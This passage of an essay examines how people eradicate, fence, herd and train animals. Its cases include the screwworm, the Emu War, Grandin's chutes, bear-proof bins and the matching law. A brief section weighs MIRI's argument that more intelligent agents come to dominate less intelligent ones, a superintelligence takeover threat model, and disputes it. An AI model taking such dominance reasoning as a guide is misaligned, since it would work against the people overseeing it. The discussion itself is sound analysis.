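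The removal threshold still applies. With λ = 5 per generation, more than 80% of matings must be sterile, which takes more than four sterile males for each wild one. If the factory can supply only 3,000 sterile males for 1,000 wild ones, a quarter of matings are fertile and the 1,000 wild females become 1,250. The next release of 3,000 then falls further short. A programme with slightly too few flies can therefore fail almost completely, even if its staff know what to do.

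### The screwworm's return

Screwworm larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, including cattle, pets and occasionally people. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports that the United States eradicated the fly in 1966 after releasing sterile males. The United States and its partners then drove it south through Mexico and Central America, reaching eastern Panama by 2006. They kept releasing sterile flies there to stop it returning from South America. When the fly reached the Florida Keys in 2016, officials used sterile flies to remove it within about six months.

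The barrier in Panama then failed. In 2023 Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak, which spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico. By October 2026, those countries had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. Gibbs dates the outbreak's first confirmed US case to 3 June 2026. By early November there were 116 US cases, up almost 55% in about a week. *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas* (Kite, 2026) gives a total of 128 on 12 November, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *Screwworm spreads across the Southwest as sterile fly shortage complicates response* (Davies, 2026) reports that on 1 December the fly was still spreading and too few sterile flies were available.

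People still know how to beat the screwworm, and nothing suggests that it has outwitted them, but they can't produce enough sterile flies to stop the current outbreak. After the earlier victories, the partners saved money by closing the fly factories in Texas and southern Mexico. They kept one in Panama, which was enough for a narrow barrier but far too little for an outbreak across half a continent. *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats agree the country isn't producing nearly enough flies. The motive to act is strong, because the screwworm threatens a US cattle industry worth $113 billion (*What to know about the New World screwworm fly*, ABC News, 2026), but building a factory takes time.

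### Gene drives against mosquitoes

A gene drive could in principle remove an insect with far fewer releases. A normal gene passes to about half of the offspring. Engineers add machinery that copies the gene onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it and it can spread even if it harms the insect. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues tested a drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes sterile when they inherit two copies, and it wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations.

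By the end of 2025, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Success in a cage does not show that a drive would eliminate a wild species, which has distant populations, lives through dry seasons and crosses national borders. Governments can also stop the work. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered the research group Target Malaria to stop its work, which had involved releasing genetically modified mosquitoes without a drive. A drive could cross borders and might be impossible to recall, so a government can reasonably hesitate to allow one even if it would probably work.

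### Wolves, coyotes and city rats

Americans used much the same guns, traps and poisons against wolves and coyotes. By the middle of the twentieth century they had removed wolves from nearly all of the United States south of Canada, with northern Minnesota the main exception. Over the same century coyotes spread from the west and the plains to every state but Hawaii. Wolves and coyotes differ trivially in intelligence compared with how far people exceed both, so human intelligence can't explain why wolves nearly disappeared while coyotes spread. Coyotes can breed before they are a year old, eat almost anything and live well in suburbs. The loss of wolves, which kill coyotes, probably also helped.

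Biologists disagree about how much killing coyotes reduces their numbers. A much-cited simulation by Connolly and Longhurst (1975) suggested that a population could survive the loss of about 70% of its members every year. Coyote populations can recover after a cull because breaking up a pack lets more females breed, the survivors raise larger litters, and young coyotes arrive from elsewhere. Some opponents of hunting argue that killing coyotes even produces more of them, but that would take an unusually strong response. The evidence goes against similar claims about wolves. Creel and Rotella (2010), in *Meta-Analysis of Relationships*, studied 21 North American wolf populations and found that deaths from hunting added fully to deaths from other causes. The populations declined at harvests well below the level that government policies assumed to be safe.

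Rats in cities meet none of the three conditions for eradication. They breed quickly, move in from sewers and neighbouring buildings, and live where people can't spread poison freely because of children and pets. Richardson and colleagues (2025) examined public sightings and inspection records from 16 cities and found that rat numbers rose in 11 and fell in three, including Tokyo. Resistance to poisons makes eradication harder, but even without it, rats would return to a city block whose neighbours still had them.

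### Removing the wrong animals, or moving them to the wrong place

In 1958 the Chinese government told people to destroy rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows, which ate grain. Crowds pulled down nests and banged pots to keep sparrows in the air until they fell from exhaustion. They killed hundreds of millions. The campaign was among the most successful ever at killing birds, and it required little technology, only an enormous number of people who could act together.

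But the campaign was meant to save grain, and sparrows also eat insects that damage crops. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank and colleagues, 2025) found that harvests later fell further in counties whose habitat suited sparrows, which suggests that the campaign worsened the famine that followed. Other policies caused much of the famine, so it is uncertain how much killing the sparrows contributed. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests. Chinese scientists had warned about the insects beforehand, but their warnings did not influence the decision in time.

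Elephants that raid crops in Sri Lanka sometimes kill farmers. Wildlife officers there can dart a wild bull weighing several tonnes, load it onto a truck and release it in a national park. *Problem-Elephant Translocation* (Fernando et al., 2012) used satellite collars to track elephants after 16 of these moves. Two elephants died inside the parks where officers had released them, and all the others left. Some walked back to where they came from, some wandered widely, and others settled in new areas outside the park. The paper concluded that moving elephants spread and intensified the conflict with people and increased elephant deaths.

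The officers could confine an elephant during a truck journey, but they could not make it want to stay in the park. Killing the bulls would have stopped those animals, and fencing might have kept them in, but Sri Lanka wanted to protect both its elephants and its farmers.

### When people could but don't

Efforts to remove animals can fail because people don't want the animals killed or won't pay enough to remove them. When the US Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. Bomford and O'Brien report that the Navy then had to restrict itself to nonlethal methods, which didn't work. The Navy later resumed shooting, and the island has had no goats since the early 1990s.

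People can also stop short of eradication because of the cost. Eradication costs a lot at the start, and its benefits last as long as the animals stay away. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 of benefit in thirty years is worth about $6 today. A government that discounts at this rate may prefer to keep a pest at a tolerable level year after year, even when it could eradicate it.

Japan does not want to exterminate its bears, but it has difficulty keeping them out of towns. In the fiscal year that began in April 2025, bears killed at least 13 people, more than twice the previous record of six. Many bears had come into towns after a poor crop of beechnuts and acorns, and Japan's countryside has fewer people and fewer hunters than it used to. Since September 2025, the law has let local governments authorise emergency shooting in built-up areas. In November, soldiers went to Akita prefecture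 to carry traps and transport hunters, though not to shoot bears, and the police began to allow officers to use rifles against the animals.

Japan has exterminated large carnivores before. Its wolves died out early in the twentieth century, and the southern island of Kyushu has lost its bears. The government now wants bears to live in the mountains and stay out of the towns. This is harder than exterminating them, because it has to work every autumn on tens of thousands of animals and, as with Tilikum, one failure can kill someone. Hunters killed more than 9,000 bears in fiscal 2023, but the attacks were worse two years later.

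### The emu argument

The most famous failure is Australia's Emu War. In late 1932, around 20,000 emus were eating and trampling wheat in the Campion district of Western Australia. The army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers with two Lewis light machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The birds scattered into small groups when shot at, and many kept running after they were hit. The soldiers once mounted a gun on a truck, but it couldn't keep up with the emus, and the ride was too rough to aim. They withdrew after a week, having killed few birds, then returned for about a month. Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds in the second attempt, but the ratio of exactly ten rounds per bird makes those figures suspicious.

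Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, tells the story of the army's war on emus for laughs in his sceptical talk on Idle Words, with motorised army units and emus adopting guerrilla tactics. The force was actually three men with two guns, who by their own count killed about 5% of 20,000 birds. Emus can lay ten or more eggs in a clutch, and a cull this small would have failed against almost any fast-breeding animal, however stupid.

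Australians also did much better against emus once they changed their methods. The government refused later requests for soldiers and paid bounties instead, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Fences kept many of the remaining emus out of the wheat. Over a century earlier, sealers and settlers without machine guns had helped to exterminate the emus of two small islands, King Island and Kangaroo Island, within a few decades, as the birds had nowhere else to go.

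The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues in its 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control. The response adds that people could probably engineer a disease to kill all rats if they weren't worried about the consequences, and that human dominance over other species is growing rapidly as knowledge accumulates.

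The emu bounties and the island eradications support this view. People became better at killing rats on islands faster than any rat population became better at surviving there, and the area that eradication teams treat each year has grown exponentially since the 1960s. The success rate has changed little over that time, probably because the teams have moved on to larger and more difficult islands. People were also able to use sterile insects to control flies only after years of research, and practice at killing flies by hand would not have produced the same result.

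But the reply makes progress sound more automatic than it is. Americans have fought coyotes for over a century, yet coyotes live in more places than ever. The screwworm came back after people had driven it out, because keeping it out required continued spending. The reply also treated mosquitoes as a problem that people had recently become able to solve, but nearly nine years later no gene drive had been released from the laboratory. The engineered rat disease is speculation, and what happened when China killed its sparrows is a good reason to doubt that anyone could foresee the consequences if the disease worked.

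## Shaping an animal's surroundings

Fences kept emus out of Australian wheat, though the birds still wanted it. A fence is the simplest example of environment design, which means arranging an agent's surroundings so that it does what the designer wants while following its own motives. The designer leaves those motives alone and changes what the animal perceives, what it can reach or which actions are rewarded.

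*Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* (2025) describes driving an animal away from a place by making the place seem riskier or by making the food there harder to get. The first method often relies on fear or pain, so shaping an animal's surroundings isn't always gentler than using a whip or a rope. Its main advantage is that the surroundings can keep working after the person who arranged them has left.

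### Moving cattle through a chute

Slaughterhouse workers must get cattle weighing half a tonne or more to walk single file down a narrow passage, called a race or chute. They can force the animals along with electric prods, but Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, teaches workers to move cattle mostly by standing in the right place.

The method uses two facts about herd animals, as Grandin, in *Understanding Flight Zone and Point of Balance for Low Stress Handling*, explains. The flight zone is the space around an animal that makes it move away when a person enters. The point of balance, usually at the shoulder, determines which way it goes. It walks forward if the person is behind that point and backs up if the person is in front. To fill a chute, a handler takes four steps:

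1. Bring up a small group, filling the pen at the chute's entrance only halfway so that the animals have room to move.
2. Step into the flight zone of the first animal and walk quickly towards its tail, in the opposite direction to the one it should take.
3. Keep walking down the line. Each animal moves forward as the handler passes its shoulder.
4. Step back out of the flight zone. This rewards the animals for moving, much as a rider rewards a horse by slackening the reins.

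Alberta Agriculture's *Handling Cattle* puts the radius of the flight zone at 5 to 25 feet for feedlot cattle and 300 feet for cattle on open range. A completely tame animal has no flight zone, so people have to lead it instead. If the handler moves too far into the zone, cattle may rear up or run back past, and they take 20 to 30 minutes to calm down. The method therefore works only with cattle that are wary of people but not terrified.

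The chute helps handlers by controlling what the cattle see. Solid sides hide people and vehicles. According to Alberta Agriculture, cattle in a curved chute can't see the truck or restraining device until they are almost inside it, and the curve suits their natural tendency to circle. In *New economical race and crowd pen designs*, the handler's walkway runs along the inside of the curve.

Cattle may still refuse to move, or balk, because of things that people overlook. Grandin (2021), in *The Visual, Auditory, and Physical Environment of Livestock Handling Facilities*, lists sharp shadows, hissing air, a coat on a fence and a paper cup on the floor. At her university's research station, cattle began to balk after someone installed a shiny fuel tank near the chute. Livestock also tend to move towards light, so a lamp can draw them into a dark entrance. Grandin reports these results from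 small changes:

| Change | What she measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp at a dark chute entrance | Pigs that workers moved with a prod | 38% | 4% |
| A light at the entrance to the restraining device | Cattle that bellowed because of a prod | 8% | 0% |
| Air redirected at the entrance to the stunning box | Cattle that bellowed because of a prod | 4.5% | 0% |

*Auditing animal welfare practical improvements in slaughter plants* (2022) reports that 0% and 3% of cattle backed up in the chute in two counts at a plant with well-trained handlers, compared with 38% and 25% at a plant with a fault in the building. In a survey published by the US Department of Agriculture, workers had to prod 64% of the animals at one plant and 80% at another because of bad lighting and people moving in view. At four other plants, 90% of the animals went in without a prod.

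These differences are large, but the evidence behind them is fairly weak. Much of it consists of Grandin's own measurements before and after a change, without a comparison plant, and workers may use the prod less when someone is counting. None of the figures isolates the effect of the curve. Grandin (2003) also says, in *Transferring results of behavioral research to industry to improve animal welfare*, that some people buy a well-designed system and still treat their cattle roughly.

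### Taking honey from bees

Beekeepers can get a colony of tens of thousands of bees to store honey in removable frames, even though they can't herd or train the bees. Honey was much harder to collect from the straw baskets that European beekeepers once used, because the bees fixed their comb to the walls. Keepers had to cut the comb out, and many killed the colony first with burning sulphur.

In 1852 the American clergyman Lorenzo Langstroth patented a hive that avoided this. Bees leave a gap of about 6 to 9 millimetres, which beekeepers call bee space, open as a passage, but they seal narrower gaps with a sticky resin and build comb in wider ones. Langstroth hung wooden frames in a box with bee space all around each one. The bees build their comb inside the frames and keep the gaps clear, so the frames don't stick to the box.

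A modern harvest usually goes like this:

1. The keeper adds boxes of empty frames above the part of the hive where the queen lays her eggs. When flowers are plentiful, the colony fills the extra space with more honey than it needs for the winter.
2. A grid between the boxes lets worker bees through but stops the queen, who is larger, so the upper frames contain honey and no young.
3. The keeper puffs smoke into the hive. Smoke makes it harder for bees to smell the alarm scent that tells them to attack, and many respond to it by filling up on honey.
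4. The keeper lifts out the full frames, brushes off the bees, extracts the honey and returns the empty comb. The colony keeps enough honey for the winter, or the keeper feeds it sugar syrup.

The bees store honey as they would in a hollow tree, so they don't have to learn anything new or obey any instruction. The keeper only decides where the honey goes. This control is quite narrow. A keeper can't choose which flowers the bees visit, and a crowded colony may swarm, with half or more of the workers leaving with the old queen.

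### Locking up the rubbish in Durango

People can also change an animal's surroundings to keep it away. Black bears come into Durango, a Colorado city of about 18,000 people, to eat household rubbish. In *Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2018) took two pairs of neighbouring areas and randomly chose one area in each pair to receive bear-resistant bins. They handed out 1,110 bins, each with two latches that residents had to lock by hand. In the same areas, they visited homes to give advice and warned people whose rubbish was strewn about. On collection mornings from July to September, they counted the places where an animal, probably a bear, had got into the rubbish.

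| | Areas with new bins | Comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| Raids per year, 2011–2012 (before) | 62 | 67 |
| Raids per year, 2013–2016 (after) | 45 | 94 |

After adjusting for differences between neighbourhoods and for the supply of wild food, the researchers estimated the yearly chance of a raid on a given house at 2% in the areas with new bins and 5% in the comparison areas, which is the 60% reduction they report. But most of the difference came from the increase in the comparison areas, and the fall in the areas with new bins wasn't statistically significant. If some bears just moved to the next street, the comparison exaggerates the benefit to the city as a whole.

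*Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* uses data from tracking collars to estimate that the bears' relative probability of using the areas with new bins fell from about 12% in 2013 to 8% in 2016, while it rose from 11% to 12% in the comparison areas. The bears seem to have learned over several years which streets no longer offered easy food, and some may have gone to other streets instead. The estimate of the bins' effect is rough because only seven bears contributed to it.

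The residents limited the results at least as much as the bears did. Only 71% of homes in the areas with new bins secured their rubbish, compared with 51% elsewhere. A house's yearly chance of a raid was 11% on a block where 10% of homes secured their rubbish and 2% on a block where 90% did. Most of the benefit was reached once about 60% of homes complied. Durango has since introduced self-locking bins, and compliance with these was 92% in 2021.

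A locked bin only slows a bear down. Randy Gravatt, who works at a centre that tests such bins, says in Sierra Club's *A Bear for All Seasons* that he expects a bear with unlimited time would get into most of them. Cockatoos in Sydney have also learned to open bins.

Still, changing the rewards available to the bears appears to have worked better than frightening them. *Aversive conditioning increases short-term wariness but does not change habitat use* (Homstol, Raymond and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Whistler, Canada, in which researchers fired projectiles at bears over three to five days. The bears became warier for a while but kept using the same habitat, presumably because it still had food.

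### Beehive fences against elephants

An elephant's skin protects most of its body from bees, but bees can sting it around the eyes, in the mouth and on the trunk. Farmers therefore use beehive fences to protect their crops from elephants. The University of Oxford's *New study confirms beehive fences are highly effective* (2024) counts more than 14,000 hives at 97 sites in Africa and Asia.

*Impact of drought and development on the effectiveness of beehive fences* (King, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest trial, which covered up to 26 farms beside Tsavo East National Park in Kenya over nine years. The researchers hung a hive or a dummy hive every 10 metres around the crops and linked them with wire, so that an elephant pushing through would shake the hives and bring out the bees. Farmers and researchers recorded 3,999 elephant approaches, counting an animal again each time it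 visited a farm.

King and colleagues conclude that the fences deterred 76% of elephants in an average year, close to the 80% they had found in 2017 on ten of the farms. But they count an elephant as deterred if it didn't break the fence, even if it walked in through a gap near the farmhouse. Elephants broke through 1,007 times and used a gap 343 times, so 34% of the approaches ended with an elephant in the protected crops. After the researchers strung tin cans of stones across the gaps, only 16 elephants got in that way over the next two years.

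The reported success rate for the main growing seasons is 86%, an average that gives each of six seasons equal weight. Counting every elephant equally lowers it to 79%. In the worst season, elephants broke through in 28% of approaches. Good rain had brought back the crops after a drought, but bees occupied only 28% of the hives. The fences did better during the drought, when bees occupied fewer than 8% of the hives, probably because the farms had little to attract elephants. A fence can therefore look effective when elephants have little reason to cross it.

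*How Bees Deter Elephants*, a trial with fruit trees in Gabon, found that very active bee colonies deterred elephants, but quiet colonies and empty hives didn't always. Very active colonies also produced less honey, so a farmer can't maximise both honey and protection. In Kenya the honey earned about $2,250 over nine years, or less than $90 per farm, while each fence cost $550 to $850 to install. A charity paid for the hives and wire.

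Keeping elephants off one farm may also send them somewhere they do more harm. Gonçalves, Smith and O'Neill (2026), in *Elephant barrier behaviors in response to conflict mitigation fences*, tracked 20 elephants around Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. Beehive fences changed the elephants' course in 69% of encounters, compared with 36% for the river along the park's edge. Damage to crops and buildings fell from 566 incidents per year before the fences to about 118 per year afterwards. But injuries and deaths among people rose from one in the two years before to eight in the two years after, and the damage moved further from the park.

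Villagers said that elephants used to raid at night and go straight back, but now hid in patches of forest near the farms and sometimes raided by day. The study had no comparison area without fences, and eight casualties is a small number, so the fences may not have caused the change. If the fences did cause it, they protected the crops but made people considerably less safe.

### Fencing cattle with sound

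A virtual fence is a line that a farmer draws on a phone. Each cow wears a collar that tracks her position by satellite. Perea, Macon and colleagues (2026), in *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*, describe how one commercial model works:

1. When the cow comes within about 3 to 5 metres of the line, the collar plays a rising tone.
2. If she turns back, the tone stops and nothing else happens.
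3. If she crosses the line, the collar gives her a one-second electric shock.
4. If she ignores three rounds of tones and shocks, the collar stops shocking her and reports an escape.

Perea and colleagues tested the collars on 60 cows in pens with hay at both ends, closing off one end at a time. The cows were on the permitted side 97% of the time. They gave up little by staying there, however, because it had the same hay. A harder test would put poor grass on the permitted side and good grass on the other.

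Cows learn to respond to the tone alone. In a trial with 32 dairy cows, *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* reports 1.4 to 2.0 shocks per cow per day during training and 0.18 in the fourth week. By then, the cows that moved to a new plot every day heard about 14 warnings a day and turned back at almost all of them. Individual cows vary a lot. One cow in the hay experiment received 15 shocks on the first day that part of her pen was closed, while another received no warnings in the whole study.

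Virtual fencing is partly coercion. *Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare* calls it punishment, and says that neither unpleasant sounds without shocks nor reward-based methods appear to work. Sweden prohibited it until January 2026 over animal welfare concerns (Hall Hansson, 2026, *Virtual fencing in cattle production*). The main differences from a trainer using a shock collar are that the cow decides where to go within the boundary and nobody has to watch her.

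Herding cattle is harder than fencing them in. RSPCA Australia's *What are virtual fencing and virtual herding* explains that herding collars need an extra signal, such as a vibration, to prompt the animal to move, while sounds guide its direction. Cattle have more to learn before they can avoid the shocks, and there is little research on how this affects their welfare.

### Knowledge, space and upkeep

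Designers need to know what an animal notices, which may differ greatly from what people notice. Grandin and her students led young horses past a brightly coloured plastic playset 15 times, until the horses stopped reacting. When the researchers turned the playset by 90 degrees, the horses reacted as if it were new. A designer who assumed that horses recognise objects the way people do would not have expected this.

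Designers also need control of the space, which can be a political problem. A slaughterhouse owner can move a lamp without asking anyone. But in American cities, Johnson and colleagues point out, wildlife agencies usually have the job of reducing conflicts with bears, while city governments control the rubbish. An agency may therefore know what would work but lack the power to do it.

Someone also has to maintain the design. Three of the 60 virtual-fence collars failed within 18 days, and on average bees used only about half of the Kenyan hives in a given year. Regular measurement can help people notice slow decline, which is easy to miss, as when a slaughterhouse floor wears smooth and more animals slip. *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements* reports that 7.7% of cattle vocalised during handling and stunning before outside audits began, and that audits of 32 beef plants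 in 2010 showed a huge improvement. The plants probably changed their equipment and their handling at the same time, so design can't explain all of the improvement.

### Deduction or trial and error?

Most of this knowledge began with people watching animals. *Factors that impede animal movement at slaughter plants* draws on Grandin's observations in more than 200 plants. Probably no one could have deduced that a paper cup would stop a half-tonne animal, but the remedy is obvious once someone has seen it happen.

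People can also use a method for centuries without knowing why it works. Roman farmers smoked their beehives nearly two thousand years before chemists identified the bees' main alarm scent in 1962. Langstroth designed his hive by reasoning from an observation. He had found that bees left a shallow gap under the lid of his hive unsealed, and in 1851 he realised that the same gap around each frame would make the frames removable.

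Beehive fences also grew out of local knowledge. According to Scientific American's *Living ‘Bee Fences’ Protect Farmers from Elephants, and Vice Versa*, Indigenous communities had believed for thousands of years that elephants fear bees, and Lucy King confirmed it in a study published in 2007. That same year she watched an elephant rest calmly under a tree with a beehive in it. The colony may have been quiet, as the Gabon trial suggests, but it took more fieldwork to find this out.

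Theory contributed more to the virtual fence, since its designers could rely on decades of research into how animals learn from consequences. Even so, Perea and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to train the cattle and for how long, with protocols lasting from 3 to 16 days.

Deduction worked best in Durango. Before the results came in, other researchers had used a mathematical model of how bears weigh food against risk to predict that bears would largely avoid built-up areas once people had cut the available food by 55 to 70%. In the experiment, most of the benefit came by about 60% compliance. The prediction is impressive, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The researchers did not foresee that raids would rise so much in the areas without new bins, or that so many residents would leave their new bins unlocked.

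## Training with rewards

Trainers usually use rewards to get an animal to do something it would never do by itself, such as a monkey holding out its arm for a needle. Physical barriers such as curved chutes and locked bins can't produce these actions, because they only steer what an animal already does. Trainers can't tell the animal which behavior they will reward, so it has to learn this from when it gets the reward.

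### Teaching a monkey to give blood

Laboratories and zoos often need blood from their animals, and many get it by sedating the animal or restraining it in a special cage. In *Training Rhesus Macaques for Venipuncture Using Positive Reinforcement Techniques* (2008), Coleman, Pranger and colleagues taught eight macaques and four chimpanzees to cooperate instead. Each animal had to put an arm into a plastic sleeve on its cage, hold a peg at the far end and keep still while someone drew blood.

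No untrained macaque does all this by chance, so a trainer who waited to reward the finished action would wait forever. Shaping gets around this by rewarding small steps towards the target. The plan had ten steps, which come down to six:

1. Hang the sleeve on the cage and reward the monkey for exploring it.
2. Reward it for sitting in front of the sleeve, then for putting an arm in, then for touching the peg.
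3. Reward it for holding the peg longer, up to 30 seconds.
4. Touch its forearm with a capped pen, then a capped needle, then a blunt needle that presses on the vein. The monkey habituates, meaning that its reaction fades because nothing bad follows.
5. Insert a real needle, and give a large piece of banana if the monkey lets someone draw blood.
6. Hand the routine over to the vets or research staff.

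Timing matters as much here as it does with a rein. If a trainer takes two seconds to hand over a treat, the monkey may have already let go of the peg, and the treat then rewards letting go. Trainers therefore use a marker signal, often a click from a small plastic device. First they click and immediately feed the animal, repeating this several times. *Blood Sampling in Göttingen Minipigs* reports that pigs connected the sound with apple juice after a few trials. The trainer can then click at the exact moment the animal gets something right and deliver the food a little later.

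Most of the macaques and chimpanzees could also drink juice while they kept an arm in the sleeve. If an animal pulled its arm out early, the trainer took the bottle away. This is negative punishment, so the method did not rely only on rewards, though the punishment was very mild compared with a shock or a rope.

The finished routine is a chain of actions in which each one sets up the next and the main reward comes at the end. The chimpanzees lived in groups, so their chain began with walking to a particular place in the enclosure. Trainers can also build a chain backwards. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, describe an exhibit in which a chicken pulled a loop to release a toy capsule, then pecked the capsule down to a customer. They taught the peck first, with capsules that lay still, and added the loop afterwards. Each new action then led to one the chicken already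 knew would bring food.

Training took an average of 258 minutes per macaque, in 50 sessions over 6.6 months, and 219 minutes per chimpanzee, in 31 sessions over seven months. All four chimpanzees and six of the eight macaques learned to give blood reliably, which meant cooperating in at least four sessions out of five. Training failed with only one of the other two macaques, who pulled his arm away whenever someone tried to draw blood. The other accepted the needle, but the trainers stopped because his blood didn't clot normally.

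Chimpanzees are generally cleverer than macaques, but the two species needed about the same number of minutes of training. The comparison is weak because it involved so few animals and the chimpanzees had already learned to present a body part for injections. Still, it gives no sign that cleverer animals are harder to train.

Other animals have learned similar tasks faster. *Assessing Physiological and Behavioral Stress Parameters in Trained Goats* reports that preparing goats for blood sampling took an average of eight 13-minute sessions, and *Clicker Training in Minipigs to Reduce Stress during Blood Collection* describes 12 days of short sessions. Social rank can matter more than the difficulty of the task. In *A protocol for training group-housed rhesus macaques*, Kemp, Thatcher and colleagues (2017) taught 61 of 65 monkeys to sit by their own targets. Males needed two 15-minute sessions,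 high-ranking females needed six, and low-ranking females needed eleven.

Individual animals also differ a lot. Reamer, Haller and colleagues (2014), in *Factors affecting initial training success of blood glucose testing in captive chimpanzees*, asked 123 chimpanzees to let someone prick a finger or toe and collect the blood. Nearly 30% allowed the whole procedure the first time without being trained for it, though all were regularly trained with rewards on other tasks. Chimpanzees whose keepers rated them as more open were more likely to take part.

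Christmas, one of six monkeys in *Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques*, was at the other extreme. The trainers wanted to collect saliva by having the monkeys chew a flavoured rope. Five did so within three sessions, but after three months of attempts Christmas still only licked the rope or unravelled it. The six monkeys also had to hold out a leg for a needle, and the trainers moved a wall of the cage inwards to get four of them started. Even a programme based on rewards may therefore need some coercion.

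*Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that methods like these have let zoos give up much of the sedation and restraint they once used for routine veterinary care. But it also notes that only a handful of publications have measured how reward training affects animal handling in zoos. Keepers whose animals refused have less reason to publish, so typical success rates are probably lower than the published ones.

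### The matching law

An animal always has something else it could be doing, and the value of a reward depends on what that is. The matching law expresses this for two activities:

B1 / (B1 + B2) = R1 / (R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are how much the animal does of each activity, and R1 and R2 are the rewards it gets from each. The share of the animal's behaviour that goes to an activity equals the share of its rewards that comes from that activity.

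*Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, reports this pattern in three pigeons. Each pigeon could peck two keys, which delivered grain at unpredictable times. Herrnstein varied how often each key delivered grain but kept the total at about 40 rewards an hour. In one arrangement, the better key delivered grain every 1.8 minutes on average and the other every nine minutes, or 33.3 and 6.7 rewards an hour. The law predicts that 83% of the pecks (33.3/40) will go to the better key. Across all the arrangements, the largest deviation from the prediction was only about 8%.

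The match depended on a 1.5-second delay after a pigeon changed keys, during which neither key gave food. Without this delay, two pigeons that got about 66% of their food from one key directed only 50% and 56% of their pecks at it. The law is therefore a good approximation under suitable conditions, but it can't be relied on to predict exact percentages outside the laboratory, such as for a dog in a park.

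Suppose an owner rewards a dog 12 times an hour for staying close, and each treat is worth as much to the dog as one interesting smell or chase.

| Where they are | Rewards per hour from the owner | Rewards per hour from everything else | Predicted share of behaviour for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare yard | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| A wood full of rabbits | 12 | 36 | 25% |
| The same wood, with many more treats | 108 | 36 | 75% |

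The first two rows show that an owner using the same treats with the same dog loses two-thirds of its attention by walking into the wood. Regaining that attention takes nine times as many treats, or much better ones. This fits the trials of electric collars, where dogs came readily to a trainer standing beside them but didn't give up a chase for food.

A version for a single activity is B = kR / (R + Rₑ), where k is the highest rate the animal can reach and Rₑ is the reward it gets from everything else. *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect* (McDowell, 1982) reviews evidence that the equation also holds for people. In one experiment, people could press two buttons for money. The first always paid 70 times an hour, but they pressed it less as the second button's payments rose from 5 to 211 an hour.

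McDowell also fitted the equation to the scratching of an 11-year-old boy, whose family reinforced it by telling him off. The estimates were k = 256 scratches an hour and Rₑ = 50, in units worth one reprimand each. At 20 reprimands an hour, the equation gives 256 × 20/70, or about 73 scratches an hour. If the boy had got much less reward from other things, say Rₑ = 10, the same reprimands would have supported about 171 scratches an hour. The curve fits the data almost perfectly, but a close fit is easier to get with two adjustable numbers and only four observations of the family.

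A trainer can therefore gain control by giving more reward or by leaving the animal with fewer attractive alternatives. Laboratories remove most of the alternatives. Herrnstein kept his pigeons at 80% of their free-feeding weight, in a box with little besides two keys and a food hopper. Their behaviour was orderly partly because they had little else to do.

### Flying a hawk

A trained hawk can fly away for good whenever it is released, and food is nearly the only thing a person can offer it to come back. Falconers therefore control how hungry the bird is by weighing it every day and adjusting its meals. Many fly their birds at roughly 10 to 20% below the weight the birds would reach with unlimited food.

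Falconers also train their birds by shaping. The bird first eats from the glove, then steps onto it for meat, then flies to it on a light line from further and further away. After a few weeks the falconer takes the line off. In the United States, many falconers trap a young wild hawk in autumn, hunt with it through the winter and then release it, so the method doesn't depend on breeding for tameness.

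Under the matching law, sitting in a tree is about as rewarding to a well-fed hawk as a scrap of meat, so the hawk may ignore the falconer's glove for hours. Hunger makes the meat more rewarding than sitting. But a falconer who underfeeds a bird too much will weaken it, and a small falcon of around 100 grams can starve after losing only a few more grams, so falconers weigh their birds to the gram.

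Hunger doesn't bring a hawk back if it can find food elsewhere. A hawk that kills a rabbit out of sight can eat its fill and has no reason to return that day. Falconers hurry to the kill and offer meat on the glove in exchange, and they fit their birds with radio or satellite transmitters because some still go missing. Food does give falconers control, but maintaining it takes daily work, and it lasts only while the bird is hungry.

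### Detection rats and Navy dolphins

Some trained animals do jobs that people can't do as well. The charity APOPO trains African giant pouched rats in Tanzania to scratch the ground when they smell explosives. The rats are too light to set off a mine. The training uses a click and food and takes roughly nine months to a year.

Poling and colleagues (2011) report that in 2009 the rats searched 93,400 square metres in Mozambique and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors then found no more mines there. The rats raised 0.33 false alarms per 100 square metres, or about 300 in total, which is about three for every real find. That many false alarms is acceptable because each one only requires some careful digging, whereas a missed mine can blow off someone's leg.

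APOPO's rats also sniff sputum samples for tuberculosis. In a study of 10,523 patients, Poling and colleagues (2010) found that the rats identified 620 cases that clinics had missed under the microscope, increasing the number of cases detected by 44%. The trainers can't reward a correct answer that nobody knows yet, so they mix in samples from patients already known to have the disease and reward the rats for identifying those.

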